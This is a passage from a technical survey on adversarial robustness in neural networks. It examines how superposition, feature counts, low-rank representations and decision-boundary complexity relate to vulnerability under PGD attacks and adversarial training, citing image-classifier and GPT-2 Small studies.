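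An attacker can break that condition. Raising the hundred other features by 0.1 gives the last feature a reading of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if it were fully active, even though the attacker hasn't changed it. Superposition works on natural inputs because few features are active at a time, but an attack can activate many of them slightly. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) draws the same distinction between reliability and robustness, because the usual guarantees for superposition average over combinations of features chosen without regard to how their directions overlap.

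The link to adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small networks became more vulnerable as they represented more features per dimension. The paper made no firm claim about larger networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), earlier titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Since the correct label can be recalculated after an attack, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

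If wᵢ is the direction for class i, the best Euclidean attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ). The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with those of j and k. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the predicted ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

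This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause. The linear classifier with a hundred weak features is also fragile, and it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Each feature is usually zero, and the sparsity is the probability that it is zero. Greater sparsity makes interference between features rarer, so the model represents more of them.

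The weight matrix has one column per feature. A column's length is about 1 if the model represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared weights roughly equals the number of features represented. Dividing that sum by the number of dimensions, 20, gives the features per dimension, and any value above 1 implies superposition.

In models with ordinary training, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Opposite features interfere very little because activating one gives the other a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. Gorton and Lewis also trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, limiting each attack to a Euclidean distance of 10% of the input's length. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than the models with ordinary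 training. In the pair they examined closely, the model without adversarial training had about twice as much interference on average.

Some robust models withstood attacks better than expected from their number of features, so the way the features overlap seems to matter too.

Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training drops the non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. To test this, Elimadi took the same toy model and multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested (0.78 to 0.90). The ordinary model kept all 100 features at sparsity levels 0.88 and 0.90.

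The match is perfect, but unsurprising given the data. The attack radius was 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.90, the radius is about 0.9, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore outweigh any weak feature, and the model loses little by ignoring it, since omitting a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much squared error as omitting a strong one. The experiment confirms that adversarial training drops features much smaller than the attack, but it doesn't show that the features of natural images divide so neatly into strong and weak.

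When all the features had the same size, the adversarially trained models still dropped more of them than the ordinary models. But Elimadi chose the range of sparsities where this difference appears. At sparsities of 0.70 and below, both kinds of model dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

In a toy model, the researcher decides what the features are. In a trained network they are unknown, so researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations. It has a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the layer has units, and must reconstruct each set of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

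‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where x′ is the reconstruction and zᵢ is the weight on direction i. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero. Researchers treat the directions as the network's features.

The number of features depends partly on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty and a large dictionary, it can split one feature into several. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't prove that the network uses the directions in its own computation, a limitation *The Ball and the Box* also notes.

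Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using the reconstruction error of autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained against Euclidean attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many features at once.

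Gorton and Lewis argue that more superposition makes activations harder to reconstruct, and they know of no explanation for the lower error except less superposition. But an autoencoder can also reconstruct a network's activations accurately if they vary mainly along a few directions, however many features share those directions. Putting all the networks' activations on the same scale, as Gorton and Lewis did, doesn't rule this out. The lower error could even accompany more superposition, if a robust network kept its features but used fewer dimensions.

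### Networks that gain features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features differently. They sum each dictionary direction's activation strength across many inputs and divide by the total for all directions to get its share of the activity. They then apply Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula for effective rank to these shares, instead of to the shares of the singular values, and call the result the number of effective features, F. For four equally active features, F is 4, but it falls to 1.18 if their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They measure superposition as F divided by the number of units. In toy models with known reference values, the autoencoder-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with those values.

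Bereska and colleagues applied PGD training to small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If superposition causes fragility, one would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of effective features everywhere. Instead, they found changes in both directions:

| Setting | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
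| Tasks with two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Tasks with ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

They conclude that adversarial training adds features that help a network resist attacks if it has spare capacity, but forces it to drop features if the task already takes up most of that capacity. When they cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the growth in its late layers disappeared. The toy models fit this account, since they have only 20 units to represent a hundred features. ResNet-18 resembles the 71 robust image models that Gavrikov and Keuper examined, which had many similar filters in the first layer but more varied ones in later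 layers.

Some results don't fit this account. Sometimes a small radius increased the number of features while a larger one reduced it below the starting value. Bereska and colleagues can't explain why. Some fully connected networks also had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The growth in ResNet-18 needs particular caution. The training radii were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about three times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. A network trained against such strong attacks may not be typical of robust networks. F can also rise without new features if the network uses its existing ones more evenly. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks, not as a literal count of features.

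Still, these experiments are strong evidence against the claim that adversarial training always removes features. They also seem to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results. One possible reason is that ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, leaves the network much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10 does. Another is that reconstruction error and effective features measure different things.

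### Few features and low-rank features

Reducing the number of features in a network and reducing their rank, meaning the number of dimensions its activations occupy, can have opposite effects on robustness. Interference depends on how many features share the available dimensions, so it falls when the network drops features and rises when the same features occupy fewer dimensions.

Stronger weight decay seems to have caused this squeezing in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer, where the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the overlaps of the class directions and the effects of successful attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that attacks relied more on interference, but the correlation doesn't measure how easily they succeeded.

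Other researchers disagree about whether low-rank features help. In 2018 work separate from their disc experiments, Sanyal and colleagues report that forcing a network's representations into a low-rank subspace makes the network more robust. A plausible reason is that the restriction removes any part of a perturbation that lies outside the subspace. Langenberg and colleagues' theorem about projecting a linear classifier's inputs relies on a similar idea.

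*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) argues that low-rank features lead to small margins. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and for two classes it is the same as the logistic loss. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and two training examples, one from each class, have activations (11, 1) and (9, 1). The best boundary is the line where the first activation equals 10, at a distance of 1 from both points.

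Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches a different boundary. The classifier has a weight for each activation and a bias b, which acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Training approaches the separating classifier that keeps w₁² + w₂² + b² as small as possible for a given gap between the scores. Because the second activation is also always 1, it can do the same job as the bias, and splitting the job between them makes the sum of squares smaller:

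| | Weights | Bias | Scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best boundary | (1, 0) | −10 | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | (1, −5) | −5 | 1 and −1 | 0.196 |

Both classifiers give the same scores on the training data, but the one from cross-entropy has about a fifth of the margin. Its weak point is the second activation, which never varies in the data. In general, if γ is the best possible margin, b is the bias and the data have constant values Δ₁, Δ₂, … in the directions along which they don't vary, Nar and colleagues prove that the margin is at most

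1 / √(1/γ² + b²(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …))

with the weights scaled so that the smallest score gap between opposite classes is 2. In the example, this gives 1/√(1 + 25), or 0.196.

To test whether real features have this form, they trained a four-layer convolutional network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. With one training method, the activations in the last hidden layer had rank 2. With two others, 20 of the 84 dimensions accounted for almost all the variance.

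Nar and colleagues' argument is compatible with the result of Sanyal and colleagues, because low rank is harmful when only the training data have it but can help when the network imposes it on all inputs. In the example, the margin is small because the classifier responds to a direction in which the training data don't vary. If the layer held the second activation at 1 for every input, including attacked ones, the same classifier would have a margin of 1.

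A large margin in the last hidden layer also doesn't guarantee a large margin in the input space, because the earlier layers may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the activations. Nar and colleagues suggest this is partly why one of their training methods failed in the input space.

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is about a different problem, that a network may ignore useful information. Ziqing Lu, one of the lead researchers, described such a network to the University of Iowa (2026) as "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features". A companion paper, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), states that a network with d inputs can have as little as 1/√d of the robustness of the best possible classifier.

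A simple case produces the same factor. Suppose that each of d coordinates equals the label, +1 or −1. A classifier that adds them has a Euclidean margin of √d, because the smallest change that brings the sum to zero moves every coordinate by 1. A classifier that uses only one coordinate has a margin of 1. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the margins are 55.4 and 1. *Trust but Verify* (2019), which proposed an earlier version of the theory, describes this compression as a projection. A small change to the input can move its projection into the region of another class.

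The disadvantage of using fewer features depends on the attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can change all the coordinates at once, so both classifiers in this example withstand any radius below 1. Dropping features helps when they are weak, as in the linear example, where only the strong feature was larger than the attack. Gao and colleagues' argument applies to features that would have made the network more robust.

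"Low-rank" therefore has a different meaning in each of these theories. Sanyal and colleagues restrict what the network can represent, Nar and colleagues describe how the training data lie, and Gao and colleagues study useful features that the network ignores. Stevinson and colleagues point out that even two final layers of equal rank can have entirely different patterns of interference, so the rank of a representation isn't enough to predict how fragile a network is.

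### Features in GPT-2 Small

In a September 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Elimadi measured features, dimensions and circuits in the same language models. Starting from one pretrained model, Elimadi trained an ordinary copy and six adversarial ones on the same billion tokens in the same order. The main comparison uses the most robust copy that passed two checks. It had to still be able to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and a ten-step PGD attack could not do much more damage than a one-step attack. The attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the robust copy and 1.64 in the ordinary one, while both were more than 99% accurate on the task.

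Elimadi trained autoencoders of the same size on the activations entering the eighth of the model's twelve blocks. Each had 12,288 directions for 768 dimensions, with an average of 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. Using these autoencoders, Elimadi counted 1,196 active features in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary one at the relevant words of the task's prompts. Accounting for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer took 276 features in the robust copy and 343 in the ordinary one.

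The robust model used fewer directions on this task, but this doesn't mean that it represents fewer features overall. Both dictionaries were the same size, and practically every direction in them was active somewhere in the test text.

On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust copy had 360 active features and the ordinary copy had 563. But the robust copy also did worse on this task, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67. It may have fewer features because it is less skilled at it, so only the task about people is a fair comparison.

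Elimadi also measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. If the variance in direction i is proportional to 1/iᵃ, a larger exponent a means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variance as the first, and with an exponent of 2 it has a hundredth. The exponent generally rose with robustness across the seven models. This result doesn't depend on an autoencoder, so it supports the view that adversarial training simplified the representation. But it also fits the alternative explanation for Gorton and Lewis's results, in which activations become easier to reconstruct because they use fewer dimensions.

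### The size of the circuit

To find the circuit behind each copy's answers, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by estimated importance and kept the top k. The other connections received the values they would have had on a prompt with the two names swapped.

To measure how well the circuit reproduces the original behaviour, Elimadi uses its faithfulness:

F(k) = (circuit score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

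The score is how much higher the model rates the correct name than the wrong one. For example, if the full model scores 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 85%. Keeping every connection gives 100%, and keeping none gives 0%.

Elimadi repeated the comparison with a second pair of models trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text, instead of OpenWebText. The table gives the number of connections needed at each level of faithfulness:

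| Training text | Copy | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Ordinary | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| OpenWebText | Robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb | Ordinary | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb | Robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 95%, the ordinary copy trained on OpenWebText needs about half of its connections, while the robust copy needs about 6%. The ordinary copy seems to get the last part of its performance from many weak connections. Adversarial training may remove most of these, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification predicts for small traces in the weights.

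The exact ratio is uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, each roughly double the last. For the OpenWebText pair at 95%, the ordinary circuit could be from 4 to 16 times as large as the robust one. The method also doesn't search every set of connections, so smaller circuits may exist in either copy.

All four robust copies that passed the checks needed only 2,000 connections at 95%, so the difference probably isn't an accident of one training run. But the study is a preprint by a single researcher and covers only one small model and one properly matched task. Averaged across all circuit sizes, the ordinary copy recovered more of its behaviour, with an area under the faithfulness curve of 0.87 compared with 0.60. A researcher who wanted only a rough account of the behaviour could therefore find the ordinary copy simpler.

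## Are the boundaries simpler when measured?

The rank of a network's weights and the number of features don't measure how intricate its decision boundary is, even though the weights determine that boundary. Researchers who studied the boundary more directly reached opposite conclusions. In very small networks, exact counts showed that adversarial training reduces the number of pieces in the boundary, while an indirect test on CIFAR-10 suggested that robust networks have more complex boundaries. Other measurements that seem relevant, such as how quickly a network's scores change near an image, don't measure the boundary's complexity.

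### Why nobody can simply look

You can map a boundary by classifying a grid of inputs and noting where the answer changes. With ten values per coordinate, this takes 100 inputs in two dimensions but 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Mapping only a two-dimensional slice takes far less computation but can mislead. For example, if a classifier switches its answer fifty times as average brightness rises, a slice of equally bright images would show none of those switches.

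The boundary is also hard to work out from the network's weights. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, so its boundary consists of flat pieces. But the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Researchers therefore study how the training data is arranged, count the pieces in tiny networks, measure how far images are from the boundary, or measure how strongly features and scores respond to changes in the input.

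### The radius at which a flat boundary fails

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) looked for the perturbation radius above which robust training needs a more complex boundary than ordinary training. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary, but their method needs only the training data. For each image x, they take the d nearest neighbours from each other class, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10). One flat boundary can separate x from the d neighbours in any one class unless the points line up in an unusual way.

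The convex hull of the neighbours is the set of all their weighted averages. Let r be the distance from x to its nearest neighbour and r′ the distance from x to the nearest point of the hull. If all the neighbours are on one side of a flat boundary, so are all their averages. So if a classifier gives the nearest hull point the same label as x but gives the neighbours the other label, its boundary must bend.

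For example, suppose x is at (0, 0) and its two neighbours, which have the other label, are at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both neighbours are √10 (about 3.16) away from x, but the point (1, 0) on their convex hull is only 1 away. A classifier that withstands a Euclidean attack of radius 1.2 on x must give (1, 0) the same label as x. No straight line can do this and still separate x from both neighbours, because (1, 0) lies between them. A bent boundary can, and it can protect all three points up to a radius of 1.58, half the distance from x to either neighbour.

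Kienitz and colleagues call a hull point critical if r′ is less than r/2, as it is here. They write R for the smallest r in a dataset and R* for the smallest r′:

| Dataset | R/2 | R* | Share of hull points that are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.788 | 0.255 | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 5.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0% |

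For CIFAR-10, a classifier could withstand perturbations of any radius up to 1.375 (R/2) on the training images, but above 0.578 (R*) a flat boundary fails around at least one of them. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, R* is above R/2, so the paper draws no conclusion about those datasets. The SVHN values are less certain because the paper gives R* as 0.525 in a later calculation.

This test is conservative because it moves only x, while adversarial training also perturbs the neighbours. A flat boundary between x and the hull can't have a margin above r′/2. In the example, no straight line can protect all three points at radii above 0.5. Under this margin limit, the threshold for CIFAR-10 falls to 0.289, and the MNIST boundary must bend somewhere at radii between 0.83 and 1.20. The difference matters in practice because a common Euclidean training radius for CIFAR-10, 0.5, lies between 0.289 and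 0.578.

Applying the threshold to ℓ∞ attacks is harder. Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives a perturbation longer than R*. But such a perturbation reaches the critical point only if it also points in the right direction.

The argument also holds only if a bend near one image makes the whole boundary more complex. Kienitz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but acknowledge that an exact threshold for the whole dataset would require knowing the optimal boundary. In principle, a boundary could gain a bend in one place and lose several elsewhere.

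### Robust models at 132 critical points

Kienitz and colleagues tested real networks on the 132 hull points in CIFAR-10 that lie less than R/2 from their original image. They paired each of thirteen leading robust models of the time with a network of the same architecture, trained from scratch in the ordinary way. In four of the pairs, the ordinary networks gave between 50% and 62% of the hull points the same label as the original image, while the robust networks did so for 79% to 94%. The other pairs showed the same pattern. Kienitz and colleagues concluded that the robust models had learned more complex boundaries, since the boundary has to bend to keep the label the same at these points.

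This is an inference, because the researchers didn't count the pieces of any network's boundary. Ordinary networks also kept the label at at least half the points, so their boundaries probably bend there too. Robustness means keeping the same label at points close to an image, so a robust network would do well on this test whatever its boundary looked like farther away.

The correct label at these points is also unclear. Most of the hull points that Kienitz and colleagues inspected were blurred versions of the original image with no recognisable object. If such a picture doesn't belong to the original class, training at a radius that includes it adds label noise. On CIFAR-10, adding the larger set of critical points to the training data lowered test accuracy when they were given the original images' labels, but raised it when they were given the neighbours' labels. On SVHN, both versions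 lowered accuracy. Some of the extra complexity may therefore come from fitting doubtful labels, much as a classifier adds boundary pieces to fit isolated wrong labels.

The robust networks were usually less confident about these pictures, which is desirable. When the networks kept the label, the robust ones had an average confidence between 0.54 and 0.64 in three of the four pairs, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for the ordinary ones. In the fourth pair, the robust network was more confident, at 0.98 compared with 0.91.

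### Counting the pieces exactly

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, replaced inference with a count. Their algorithm uses the fact that the score of a two-class ReLU network equals F(x) − G(x), where F and G are each the maximum of a list of linear functions. The algorithm builds the two lists layer by layer. A weighted sum of such differences is another such difference, and a ReLU unit only requires the identity

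max(F − G, 0) = max(F, G) − G

The boundary is the set of inputs where F equals G. To count its pieces, the algorithm turns each linear function ax + b into a point (a, b). It pools the points from both lists and finds their upper hull, the top surface of their convex hull. A function whose point lies below this surface is never the largest, so it can't form part of the boundary. Each edge of the surface that joins an F point to a G point corresponds to one piece of the boundary.

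For the score |x| − 1, F is the maximum of −x and x, and G is the constant 1. The F points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the G point is (0, 1). The G point is above the other two, so the upper hull has two edges, each joining an F point to the G point. The boundary therefore has two pieces, the points x = −1 and x = 1. For the score |x| + 1, the G point is (0, −1), which lies below the line between the F points. No edge of the upper hull joins an F point to the G point, so there is no boundary, which agrees with the score always being positive.

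The lists grow so fast with the input dimension and the depth that Piwek and colleagues call the method impractical for large models. They tested it on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers, each with 10 units for a mixture of nine normal distributions and 30 units for a pair of interlocking spirals. Adversarial training used a one-step ℓ∞ attack. They also trained networks on inputs with random noise added. The results are averages over ten runs, and the last column is a score out of 100 for robustness to random noise, not to an attack:

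| Data | Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Clean accuracy | Noise robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Ordinary | 43 | 190 | 100% | 96.4 |
| Mixture | Random noise | 41 | 216 | 100% | 97.0 |
| Mixture | Adversarial | 36 | 172 | 100% | 97.2 |
| Spirals | Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3 |
| Spirals | Random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1 |
| Spirals | Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9 |

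Adversarial training reduced the number of boundary pieces by 16% on the mixture and 31% on the spirals. The counts varied between runs by about 5 pieces on the mixture and 20 to 30 on the spirals, so the spiral result is much clearer.

On the spirals, random noise removed 105 pieces and adversarial training removed 118, so most of the reduction didn't depend on an attacker. With only 300 training points per class, both methods may have helped mainly by training the network on more of the region around each point. The comparison is also less even because the ordinary networks sometimes failed to learn the spiral's shape at all. But a poor fit can't fully explain their extra pieces. In one pair that Piwek and colleagues plotted, the ordinary network was 99.65% accurate and had 491 pieces, while the adversarially trained one was 100% accurate and had 254.

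The number of pieces has its own weaknesses as a measure of complexity. It counts a tiny piece far from the data the same as a long one between the classes, and it ignores how the pieces fit together. It also depends on when training stops, since it typically rose, fell and then levelled off, more slowly than the number of linear regions did.

### Smoother features and less confident answers

For full-sized image networks, sensitivity is much easier to measure than shape. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained 56-layer ResNets with PGD at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, then attacked each test image and recorded how much the loss changed. Under an attack of radius 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the average change fell from 0.134 to 0.101 to 0.089 as the training radius grew. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.187 to 0.136.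 The changes varied widely between images, but the averages fell at every attack strength tested.

Wen and colleagues use the singular values of the weight matrices to explain this smoothing, since a layer with equal singular values scales all directions equally. In most layers, the standard deviation of the singular values was smaller at a training radius of 16/255 than at 4/255. For CIFAR-10, it fell in about 41 layers, by 0.116 on average, and rose in about 14, by 0.031 on average. They conclude that adversarial training smooths feature changes uniformly in all directions.

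A smaller standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean that a layer treats directions more evenly, though. Halving every singular value also halves the standard deviation, but leaves their proportions unchanged. The same gap prevents any conclusion about rank. For n singular values with mean m and standard deviation s, the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm is

√n × m / √(m² + s²)

so this effective rank rises only if s falls by a larger proportion than m does.

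Wen and colleagues also report that adversarial training concentrates test images around the decision boundary. They measured the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, which they call the "margin". As the training radius grew, these gaps clustered more closely around zero, so the networks became less confident. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the inputs, but they measured something different, so the two findings need not conflict.

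A network can have a smaller gap between class scores and still have its decision boundary farther from the input. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 10 that shrinks by 100 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.1 away. If a robust network has a gap of 1 that shrinks by 2 per unit, the boundary is 0.5 away. The robust network is less confident, but an attacker has to move the input five times as far. However, clean accuracy fell as the training radius grew, so some test images did end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

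### More classes, closer boundaries

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, measured distance in the input space, but they use "simple" to mean that a classifier has few output classes. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Each network had to recognise one chosen class, such as dogs. The simplest network grouped all the other images into a second class, and the most complex used all ten labels.

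A ten-class network has more boundaries for an attacker to cross, which would make the comparison unfair. Qian and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if it moved a dog out of the dog class or another image into it. Even so, the two-class networks were more robust, and their test images were farther from the boundary. Reducing the number of classes from ten to six helped little, but reducing it to four or two helped significantly. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

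The trend was the opposite under ordinary training, where accuracy on the same two-class task rose slightly as the network learned more labels. This may help explain why Sanyal and colleagues, who used ordinary training, found that finer labels made CIFAR-100 networks more robust. Finer labels may push an ordinary network to learn features it would otherwise ignore, while an adversarially trained network may have to place examples closer to one boundary to keep them away from another.

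Qian and colleagues then combined ten two-class networks into a ten-class classifier. Against 20 steps of PGD, its robust accuracy was 63.5%, versus 61.5% for a single ResNet-18. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since a single ResNet-50 scored 61.2%. But the combined classifier contains ten networks, so its boundary isn't necessarily simple. The experiments show that an easier task allows larger margins. They don't compare the shape of a boundary before and after adversarial training, since every network in the robust comparison was trained adversarially.

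### Complexity without adversarial training

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) held the task fixed and varied the complexity of the network. The experiments fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. In the ResNet versions, a parameter β controlled the smoothness of the activation functions, with β = 1 giving ordinary ReLU units and lower values giving smoother ones.

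To check that this changed complexity, the experimenters gradually blended one image into another, changing only the coarse patterns or only the fine detail, and recorded how much the class scores moved. The ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity is their measure of simplicity. Unlike plain sensitivity, it doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The results for ResNet-50 include PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 and Pixle, an attack that uses the network's scores but not its gradients:

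| β | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 28.1% | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 3.6% |

The more complex networks generally withstood PGD better, and so did the more complex versions of a vision transformer, whose accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 32.5%. ResNet-101's accuracy under PGD, however, fell from 35.5% to 22.4% when β went from 0.9 to 0.8, although the measured ratio moved slightly towards greater complexity. The paper suggests that numerical instability may have distorted the ratio at that setting.

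A more serious problem is that 41.2% is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training, since Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had no robust accuracy at almost the same radius. In the 2025 experiments, a one-step attack reduced the same CLIP network's accuracy to 53.9%, but another attack, which takes repeated gradient steps much as PGD does, left it at 88.3%. The repeated attack probably missed many successful perturbations, since it did worse than a single step.

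The differences between networks could partly reflect how easy each one is to attack by gradient, because smoother activations may give the attacker more useful gradients. Attacks built on the smoothest ResNet-50 worked slightly better on ResNet-101, reducing its accuracy to 53.5% rather than 55.3%. Pixle, an attack that doesn't need gradients, also did the most damage to the smoothest ResNet-50, but showed no steady trend in the other networks.

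Even with stronger attacks, this would be evidence only about which ordinary networks are less fragile. Adversarial training could make networks robust in a different way, with a simpler or a more complex boundary.

### Smooth near the data, intricate overall

The measurements would be consistent if adversarial training made a network smoother around each data point but its boundary more intricate overall. Both can be true in the example with four thresholds, where a robust classifier can have constant scores near all five points even though its boundary has four sheets, compared with one for the fragile rule.

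The evidence for smoothness near the data is good. Wen and colleagues found smaller loss changes around test images, and the curvature experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also support smoothness there. Neither set of measurements covers the whole boundary. The experiments of Qian and colleagues and the 2025 CLIP experiments don't test the reconciliation either, since they compare tasks or ordinary networks.

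For photographs, the evidence that adversarial training makes the boundary more intricate comes mainly from Kienitz and colleagues, and it covers only a small part of the boundary. All 132 of their points lie within 1.375 of a training image, so the bends they infer are also near the data. The choice of images better explains why their results differ from the curvature measurements. Those measurements describe typical images, while the 132 points come from about 0.03% of the 450,000 pairings of a CIFAR-10 training image with another class. Adversarial training could flatten the boundary near most images and bend it in the few places where the classes come unusually close.

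Only the two-dimensional experiments show a whole boundary, and their results conflict. Piwek and colleagues found fewer pieces after adversarial training, along with fewer linear regions and greater robustness to noise, so the boundary in their networks became simpler overall. Sanyal and colleagues found a more complex boundary in their disc experiment. The difference probably comes from the data. A straight line separates the discs but passes very close to them, so a robust boundary has to add bends. No straight line separates the spirals that Piwek and colleagues used, so even a fragile boundary has to wind between them, and adversarial training can remove bends that aren't needed to separate them.

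## Easy and hard training examples

Adversarial training might flatten the boundary near most images and bend it near a few because training examples differ in difficulty. Easy examples, which the network already classifies well, would smooth the boundary, and hard ones would bend it. An attack gives the easy examples more influence than they have in ordinary training, so the boundary should become smoother wherever easy examples outnumber hard ones.

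No paper seems to have stated this whole idea, but parts of it have been published. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG* (2016) argues that ordinary training lets correctly classified examples lose their influence too early. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) claims that training on hard examples makes the boundary more curved. There is good evidence that hard examples can reduce robustness, but much less evidence that easy ones smooth the boundary.

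### How an attack changes an example's influence

Let s be an example's signed score, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), and the size of its slope is

pull = 1 / (1 + exp(s))

In a linear classifier, each example changes the weights in proportion to its pull. Suppose an attack lowers every score by 4:

| Example | Clean score | Pull | Score under attack | Pull under attack |
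|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.38 | −3.5 | 0.97 |

The attack makes the easy example's pull 40 times stronger and the hard example's 2.6 times stronger. The hard example's pull is still the stronger of the two, but by a factor of 3.6 instead of 56. If the training set has 90 such easy examples and 10 such hard ones, the easy ones supply 14% of the total pull in ordinary training and 71% under attack.

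*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear classifier, an attack widens the difference between the gradients of a hard and an easy example if it lowers their scores by less than the average of the two scores. In the table, that average is 2.75, so the theorem doesn't cover an attack of 4, but the difference still grows from 0.37 to 0.70. This is compatible with the shrinking ratio between the gradients, because the difference can grow while the ratio shrinks. The ratio matters more here because it determines each example's share of the update.

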